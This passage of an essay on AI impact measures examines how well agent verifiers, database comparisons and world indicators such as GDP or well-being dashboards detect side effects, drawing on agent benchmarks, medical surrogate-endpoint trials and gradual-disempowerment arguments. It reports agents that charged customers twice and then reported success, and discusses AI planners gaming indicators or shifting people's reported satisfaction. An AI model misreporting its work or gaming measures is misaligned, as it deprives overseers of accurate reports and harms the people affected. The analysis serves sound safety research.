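Real agents create duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials in which connections to simulated services sometimes failed. If an agent charges a customer and the confirmation gets lost, it can check the list of charges before retrying. The strongest models did this and almost never charged twice. But if the first request is still on its way, the charge isn't on the list yet, and an agent that retries will charge the customer twice. The same models created duplicates in 56% of those trials. In 90% of all trials that produced a duplicate, the agent reported success.

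Li proves that checking can't prevent these duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Because of the same delay, a comparison of the records from before and after a task can miss a change that arrives after the comparison.

### Comparing the whole record

Abrich suggests that comparing the whole final state with the expected one could replace special rules for each task. Some newer systems work this way. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), a verifier for a file-archiving task missed a forbidden extra archive, and the revised version compares every file. *StateForge* (2026) rewards agents in training for making the right changes to stored records, and a new record with any extra field doesn't count as a match.

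Developers can also test a verifier before they rely on it. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work together, ran 36 results with planted violations through its own grader, which rejected all 36.

The changes a comparison can detect depend on what it compares. The table applies four simple checks to the dinner task. In each row, the agent has sent the three correct requests and also done something else.

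| What else the agent did | Which tables changed | Number of new requests | All records, before and after | Log of every write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent one request twice | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Added a rude note to one request | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Deleted an old request and restored it exactly | missed | missed | missed | caught |

The last row matters if somebody needed the old request while it was gone. Li's test counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer paid twice for a while. SABENCH uses a log of writes, so it would count both the deletion and the restoration.

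*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that can stop an unwanted change before it becomes permanent. It keeps an agent's database changes provisional, compares them with a result that somebody approved in advance, and cancels them if the two differ. In the paper's example, the agent is allowed to mark an invoice as paid, but the database automatically creates a notification as well. Nobody approved the notification, so EffectMatch cancels both changes.

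The researchers tested EffectMatch on 12 business tasks, with 39 combinations of task and planted fault. It accepted every correct run and caught every fault. If it can't confirm that it has detected every relevant change, it returns "indeterminate" and the agent isn't allowed to continue. But people had to specify the approved result for each of the 12 tasks, and EffectMatch covers only the parts of the system that they registered.

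A simulation also records only the effects its builders included. Pysklo and colleagues' copies of office services leave out internal effects, such as notifications and usage statistics, because the agent can't see them. But in AppWorld, the duplicate payment request also sent a coworker an extra notification.

Two worlds can match on every stored record and still develop differently, because some of what a program does next may depend on information outside the database. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) repeated old AppWorld runs in two ways that handled random numbers differently. In one case, both versions produced the same output and the same database rows. When the researchers then made an identical request in each, the resulting rows differed because the random-number generators were in different states. The difference was harmless, since it affected only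 password-reset codes.

### From a simulated office to the world

AppWorld's check of which tables changed is a form of coarse-graining, because it treats a world with three new requests the same as a world with four. A list of world indicators is deliberately far coarser, since an indicator like national GDP isn't meant to register a duplicate payment request. The audit is therefore only weak evidence that such a list would miss a catastrophe. But it does show that a complete record doesn't help if the comparison groups the wrong outcome with the right one. AppWorld's check had this flaw even on a task with three expected rows and a known answer.

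The tests also depended on somebody deciding which changes to permit. SABENCH's authorisation for a request to answer one email has a single entry, but even for office work people sometimes disagreed about what was permitted. An authorisation for a cancer cure would have to cover hospital closures, higher pension costs and researchers who change careers. Armstrong's penalty avoids this work by allowing any change that is small enough, so it can't distinguish a small permitted change from a small forbidden one, which is the distinction SABENCH tests.

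These tests also depend on other conditions that don't hold outside the simulation, most importantly that nothing else changes while the agent works. *SWE-Shift* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by having users and collaborators edit a software project during the agent's task. If a colleague adds working code to the file the agent is editing, the agent has to keep it. An agent that restored everything outside its task to the starting state would erase the colleague's work.

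In a before-and-after comparison, the colleague's edits would also look like the agent's. Software can often solve this by recording who made each change, but an economy has no such log. If unemployment rises by 20,000 while an AI is reorganising a country's hospitals, the figure doesn't show how many of those people lost their jobs because of the AI.

The real world also has no complete record to compare. National statistics cover a tiny part of what happens in a country, often months late, and some of what people care about leaves no record. Anyone checking a list of indicators would have far less information than AppWorld's verifier had.

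Finally, researchers can rerun a simulation. Abrich needed a starting state he could restore and a known correct solution, so he could add one change and see whether the verifier detected it. Even software is hard to restore completely. In a test by *Sandman* (2026), a service that runs and grades agents' code, ordinary resets failed to remove planted traces of earlier work, which led to 64 wrong results in 787 gradings. Checking the state before each reuse eliminated these errors, but the check doesn't cover everything, and restoring a faulty starting state also restores the fault.

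In a simulation, researchers can measure the inaction baseline by running the same period again without the agent. Nobody can restore a country to an earlier state, so its baseline is always a forecast. If GDP ends the year 2% below the forecast, the AI may have caused the shortfall or the forecast may have been wrong. Using the AI in some towns and not in others would give a rough comparison, but only for effects that stay within a town, unlike a cure for cancer, which would soon reach all of them.

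## Can measured variables stand in for welfare?

Suppose an AI has finished its work, and accurate measurements show that every listed indicator is at its forecast value. What people can conclude depends on what they use the indicators for.

An indicator used as an alarm only has to change when something large happens, but one used as part of a guarantee that people are no worse off has to track how well they live. A smoke detector, for example, can warn a household of a fire, but its silence doesn't show that the family is healthy.

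Let ΔW be the change in how well people live, compared with the baseline. A list works as an alarm for losses larger than K if

$$\Delta W < -K \ \Rightarrow\ \text{at least one indicator moves}.$$

A guarantee is the same condition with K = 0, so every loss must move an indicator, whatever its size or cause. With a large K, only disasters have to move one. An alarm can also be set off by something other than a loss. For example, a change in the temperature of Venus could reveal an AI's power before the AI has hurt anyone.

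Many objections to indicators apply to using them as a guarantee but not as an alarm. GDP, for instance, is a poor measure of welfare, but it would be hard to destroy a country's cities without changing its GDP. A critic of the alarm would have to describe something large that changes none of the indicators, as gaming or offsetting might.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have tested the guarantee many times. A *surrogate endpoint* is something they measure in place of how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials rely mainly on surrogates, depending on the disease and the definition. Surrogates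 make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but researchers learn less about harms from short, small trials.

The best-known failure involves heart attack survivors. Those who have extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether three of these drugs saved lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo for the main comparison. So the indicator had already responded to treatment in every patient they compared.

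After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The final paper, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), couldn't explain the extra deaths. It also compared non-fatal problems, including fainting, angina, heart failure and further heart attacks, and found no difference between the groups. A longer list of measurements would therefore have missed the danger too, unless it included deaths. This suggests that adding several related indicators may not make up for a weak one.

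The second trial, ACCORD, concerned diabetes. People with type 2 diabetes and high *glycated haemoglobin*, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, have more heart attacks and strokes. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) assigned 10,251 high-risk patients to intensive or standard treatment. Intensive treatment aimed for a level below 6.0%, close to normal, and standard treatment for 7.0% to 7.9%. Within a year, typical levels were 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

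The researchers ended the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other. The risk of death was 22% higher, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%. Heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, taken together, were slightly less common under intensive treatment, but chance could explain the difference.

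Other trials lowered the same indicator with different results, as a comparison in *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* shows.

| Trial | Glycated haemoglobin, intensive and standard | Deaths under intensive treatment | Severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 6.4% and 7.5% | 22% higher | 16.2% and 5.1% |
| ADVANCE | 6.4% and 7.0% | 7% lower, not significant | 2.7% and 1.0% |
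| VADT | 6.9% and 8.4% | 6.5% higher, not significant | 21.1% and 9.9% |

In the ACCORD and ADVANCE trials, the final value of the indicator didn't determine what happened to the patients. Both trials brought it to 6.4%, but only ACCORD found a rise in deaths. The patients in ADVANCE started with lower blood sugar, and the rate of dangerous side effects also differed between the trials.

A simple equation separates the two ways a treatment can affect someone:

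$$\Delta W = k\,\Delta I + B.$$

ΔI is the change in the indicator, k is how much a unit of that change matters to the patient, and B is the treatment's total effect through routes that bypass the indicator. In CAST, B was harmful and outweighed any benefit from a steadier heartbeat. An AI that holds an indicator fixed makes ΔI zero, so ΔW equals B, and the AI's entire effect on people comes through routes the indicator doesn't measure. Adding indicators can cover more of those routes, but a guarantee requires covering all of them.

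A strong correlation between a measured variable and welfare isn't enough to show that the variable can stand in for welfare. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* repeats a warning from two statisticians, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". In medicine, patients with a better reading on a test often live longer. Researchers much less often find that treatments which improve the reading more also extend life more, and they need many trials to establish this.

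Some surrogates have passed that test or come close. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes blood pressure in heart disease and eye pressure in glaucoma as well established. For many others, nobody has assembled the evidence. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) summarises a review of 37 surrogates that the US drug regulator accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis that combined trial results to check the surrogate's link to any outcome patients care about.

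An AI's plan for a country would be in a worse position than a new drug, because there would be no earlier trials of similar plans to learn from. A planner heavily penalized for changing the indicators also searches for whatever keeps them still, whereas the makers of encainide weren't searching for a drug that would suppress irregular heartbeats and kill the patient.

Both trials are much weaker evidence against using indicators as alarms. Extra heartbeats did identify patients in danger, at least until a drug suppressed the beats. In each trial, the number of deaths also served as an alarm, and the researchers stopped the treatment because of it.

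### What GDP leaves out

GDP is a surrogate with the same weakness on a much larger scale. It is the market value of what a country produces, and people often treat it as a measure of how well the country is doing. In 2008 the French government asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on GDP's shortcomings.

Their 2009 report recommended measuring people's well-being as well as production. Traffic jams make life worse but can raise GDP, because drivers burn more petrol. GDP leaves out leisure and most unpaid work at home. It also doesn't measure how income is distributed, so most people can become poorer while average income rises. The commission named eight aspects of well-being that statistics should cover: material living standards, health, education, work and other activities, political voice, social connections, the environment and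 insecurity.

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine several of the missing things into one number. They imagine a person who will live as a random member of some country's population, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. In the simplest version, that person's expected lifetime utility is

$$U = e\left(\bar u + \log c + v(\ell) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\right),$$

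where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and σ measures how unequal consumption is. The constant ū sets how much a year of life is worth in itself. Jones and Klenow then ask what fraction of American consumption would make life in the United States exactly as good as life in the other country.

Take France in 2005. Its GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, and its consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived about 80 years compared with 77, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and had less inequality, with σ at 0.42 compared with 0.54. In the simple formula, the difference in inequality is worth

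$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.54^2 - 0.42^2\right) \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6% more consumption. The full calculation uses household surveys and gives inequality somewhat more weight.

| Measure | France compared with the US |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67% |
| Consumption per person | 60% |
| Longer lives | adds about 10 points |
| Less inequality | adds about 10 points |
| More leisure | adds about 10 points |
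| Welfare | 92% |

By this measure France was only 8% behind the United States, although its GDP per person was 33% lower. The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much harm an AI could do without changing GDP. If its work shortened French lives by three years but left production unchanged, the loss would be comparable to about a tenth of American consumption.

Jones and Klenow also found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per person and their welfare measure across a broad range of countries, which supports using GDP as a stand-in for welfare. Yet the two measures differ by about 35% in the typical country among the 13 they studied most closely. The correlation is still high because the gap between rich and poor countries is so large that errors of 35% hardly change the ranking. GDP is therefore good enough for an alarm meant to detect a country's ruin, but a guarantee of welfare requires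 detecting much smaller losses. A comparison between countries also doesn't show what happens to welfare when somebody deliberately holds one country's GDP steady.

### The problem of weights

Combining the parts of welfare into a single number requires exchange rates between them, and reasonable people can choose very different ones. Jones and Klenow had to choose between asking how far American consumption would have to fall before life in the US was as bad as life in a poor country, and asking how far consumption in the poor country would have to rise before life there was as good as in the US.

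Suppose people live 50 years in the poor country and 80 in the rich one, and a year of life is worth 1 unit of utility in the first and 5 in the second. These figures are made up, but the formulas are Jones and Klenow's. The part of the welfare gap that comes from shorter lives is

$$\frac{50-80}{80}\times 1 = -0.375 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{50-80}{50}\times 5 = -3,$$

depending on the question. On a logarithmic scale, the first is a loss of 31% and the second a loss of 95%. Jones and Klenow mostly use the first question because it is the more cautious one, but they admit that its treatment of short lives in very poor countries "seems extreme". An AI that used it to compare harms would have a reason to let the harm fall on the poor, since the formula counts a year of their lives for less.

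The measure also leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Jones and Klenow (2016) explain in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* that it uses one year's data and assumes that leisure and death rates at each age will stay the same. The measure is therefore a poor fit for a country that an AI is reorganising.

### Capabilities and satisfaction

Sen had argued since 1979 that neither income nor pleasure is the right thing to compare. His *capability approach* starts with *functionings*, the things people manage to do and be, such as being well fed, moving around freely or taking part in public life. A person's *capability* is the set of functionings they could choose from.

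His standard example is a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both are undernourished, so a nutrition indicator gives the same reading for each, but the one who fasts could eat. If an AI took away that option and the person went on fasting, no measurement of their diet or weight would change.

This makes capability a better account of what a guarantee should protect, but much harder to measure, because it depends on what people could have done. Measuring it resembles measuring reachable states, applied to people's options instead of the AI's. Designers would also have to decide which capabilities to include. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central ones, while Sen has declined to fix a list and would leave the choice to public discussion. That is reasonable for a democracy, but designers need a list to define an AI's penalty before the AI starts.

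Another approach is to survey people, often by asking them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The advantage over every formula above is that each person weighs health, money, freedom and company for themselves, so the statistician doesn't have to.

The main problem is *adaptation*. People who have lived with hardship for years may come to expect little and report that they are content. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widowers complained about their health far more often than widows, although the widows were probably no healthier. In 1978 the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours.

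People do not fully adapt to every harm. In surveys that followed the same people for years, the psychologist Richard Lucas found lasting falls in life satisfaction after unemployment and after severe disability. Satisfaction may therefore be a reasonably good way to detect sudden harm. It is less useful for detecting slow harm, because people's expectations have time to fall too. Gaming would also be a severe problem, because an AI that talks to people every day could change how satisfied they say they are without changing their lives.

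### Dashboards of several measures

The commission preferred a *dashboard*, a set of measures read side by side, to a single index. Its report compares a single index to a car dial that shows the sum of the speed and the remaining fuel. A driver needs both figures and can't tell from their sum when to slow down or refuel.

An AI could treat a dashboard as a set of separate limits, one for each indicator. Nobody would then have to decide how many dollars of GDP equal a year of life, because the AI couldn't trade one for the other. This seems to be the strongest argument for dashboards. But the AI would also have to refuse trades that almost everybody would welcome, such as a tiny rise in air pollution in return for thousands of lives.

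Separate limits on each indicator can miss harmful changes in distribution. Suppose 100 people earn $30,000 each, and an AI's plan takes $10,000 from half of them and gives it to the other half. Average income is unchanged, but with the logarithmic utility that Jones and Klenow use, the result is as bad as if everyone had lost 5.7% of their income. A measure of inequality would catch this change, but it could miss changes in how problems overlap. If 20 people in a town are poor, 20 are ill and 20 are lonely, those could be 60 people with one problem each or the same 20 people with all three, and three separate indicators would give the same readings in both cases.

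The United Nations is now trying to agree on such a dashboard for governments. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed a group of independent experts to recommend a limited set of indicators that go beyond GDP. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), proposes 31 indicators, about half of them from the UN's existing development goals, according to a UN timeline (United Nations, 2026). The aim at a UN event in October 2025 had been 15 to 20. The proposed indicators cover current well-being, equity and inclusion, sustainability and resilience, and foundations such as peace and human rights.

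The countries haven't adopted it yet. More than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors sent in comments over the summer. Some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and others wanted a single index, according to a September paper. The process resumed on 10 November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia, which plan consultations and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

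The disagreement over a headline number is another instance of the problem of weights. The process has also revealed practical difficulties that an AI's designers would share. Several delegations raised missing data and weak statistical offices. Mexico has been able to match 21 of the 31 indicators to its own work. Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being. Despite years of practice, it discovered important gaps, including in how it covered unpaid care, only when the COVID-19 pandemic exposed them, and it then changed the indicators.

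The dashboard can still serve as an alarm despite these problems. Its 31 indicators respond to more kinds of harm than GDP does, and officials can add more. But the UN experts designed them to inform decisions made by people, who can notice when a figure no longer measures what it used to.

### Healthy figures and lost influence

The most serious challenge to using economic indicators as alarms comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could slowly lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and around 60% of US GDP has gone to workers for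 over a century.

AI could weaken that dependence as it becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs. A company that insists on human staff would lose customers to one that doesn't. Workers would earn less, so their spending would have less influence on what the economy produces. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people could use their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

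In the milder version of this future, people stay rich. They might live on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the economy "might appear to be thriving by traditional metrics", although hardly any of its growth would serve human purposes. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy still looks wealthy.

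A made-up economy shows which figures would reveal the change.

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Household consumption | 700 | 800 |
| Consumption as a share of GDP | 70% | 40% |
| Workers' share of GDP | 60% | 10% |

Someone who watched only GDP and consumption would see good news. But the two shares fall sharply, so someone who also tracked them would see a warning. The argument is therefore stronger against a careless choice of indicators than against indicators in general.

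Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. Suppose 10,000 AI systems together reduce the workers' share from 60% to 10%. Each is responsible for about 0.005 percentage points, too little to incur a meaningful penalty, as with the fifty modest plans. Measured against Davidad's broader baseline, the change would be the full 50 points, but no single system could correct it, and it isn't obvious which of them should stop.

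Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, thinks a smooth slide into human powerlessness is unlikely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They treat technology as the driving force and leave out the ways people organise, resist and come into conflict. Jedlička expects the future to branch and reverse, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as opening a door that people still decide whether to go through.

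Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that people might notice, but expect that people's power to respond would already be shrinking. Neither side has much direct evidence, since nobody has observed an economy that doesn't need human labour. Jedlička argues persuasively that a change this large would meet opposition, but doesn't show that the opposition would succeed. He also expects that the opposition could cause major conflict.

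Jedlička's reply also implicitly gives indicators a larger role, because it relies on the sociological principle that people respond to their interpretation of a situation, which may differ from the situation itself. Depositors who believe a sound bank is failing will withdraw their money. Conversely, if official figures look healthy, people have less reason to think anything is wrong, so the resistance Jedlička expects may come late.

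Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people remained as well off as before, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards its own ends. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction could therefore stay level through what they regard as a catastrophe. The capability approach supports their view, because people who can no longer choose their society's course have fewer options even if their daily lives go on as before. Someone who cares only about satisfaction might reply that nothing of value has been lost.

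### A baseline that contains harm

Even if the indicators tracked welfare perfectly, holding them fixed would keep people near a baseline in which some die of curable diseases and others are too poor to eat properly. Jones and Klenow estimate that shorter lives alone reduce welfare by 15% to 50% in the developing countries they examined. An AI that holds the death rate where it would otherwise be preserves the deaths from curable diseases along with the things people value.

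How bad this is depends on the baseline. By Jones and Klenow's measure, average welfare grew by 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, with longer lives accounting for more than a percentage point of annual growth almost everywhere outside sub-Saharan Africa. With a starting-state baseline, an AI would treat this progress as a change to resist. With an inaction baseline, it could let the progress continue but would be penalised for speeding it up.

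One remedy is a one-way limit, which lets deaths fall below the forecast but not rise above it. This suits a guarantee, where the designers know which direction is better, but it makes an alarm less effective. If deaths in a country suddenly fell by half, that would be wonderful news, but it would also be a sign that something had gained enormous power over people's lives. Designers who want both a guarantee and an alarm may need two lists, with one-way limits on things people value and two-way limits on things like the temperature of Venus.

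A more general reply is that the rule is meant to be temporary and to apply to a single system. It doesn't restrict doctors, governments, charities or anyone else, so they can still try to prevent the baseline deaths that this AI fails to prevent. People can relax the rule once they understand the AI well enough to trust it with more.

The strength of this reply depends on how long the rule lasts. Suppose the rule delays a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year, but lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by a tenth of a percentage point. The lower risk saves an expected 10,000 lives. A two-year delay loses 2,000 lives and is clearly worthwhile on these figures, but a ten-year delay loses 10,000, which cancels the benefit. However, the delay harms people who are ill now, while the benefit is spread over everyone.

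The other half of the reply could also fail. If the rule seems to work, regulators may want every powerful AI to follow it. Then no other powerful AI would be free to develop the treatment, and the people waiting for it would have to rely on the slower progress already in the baseline.
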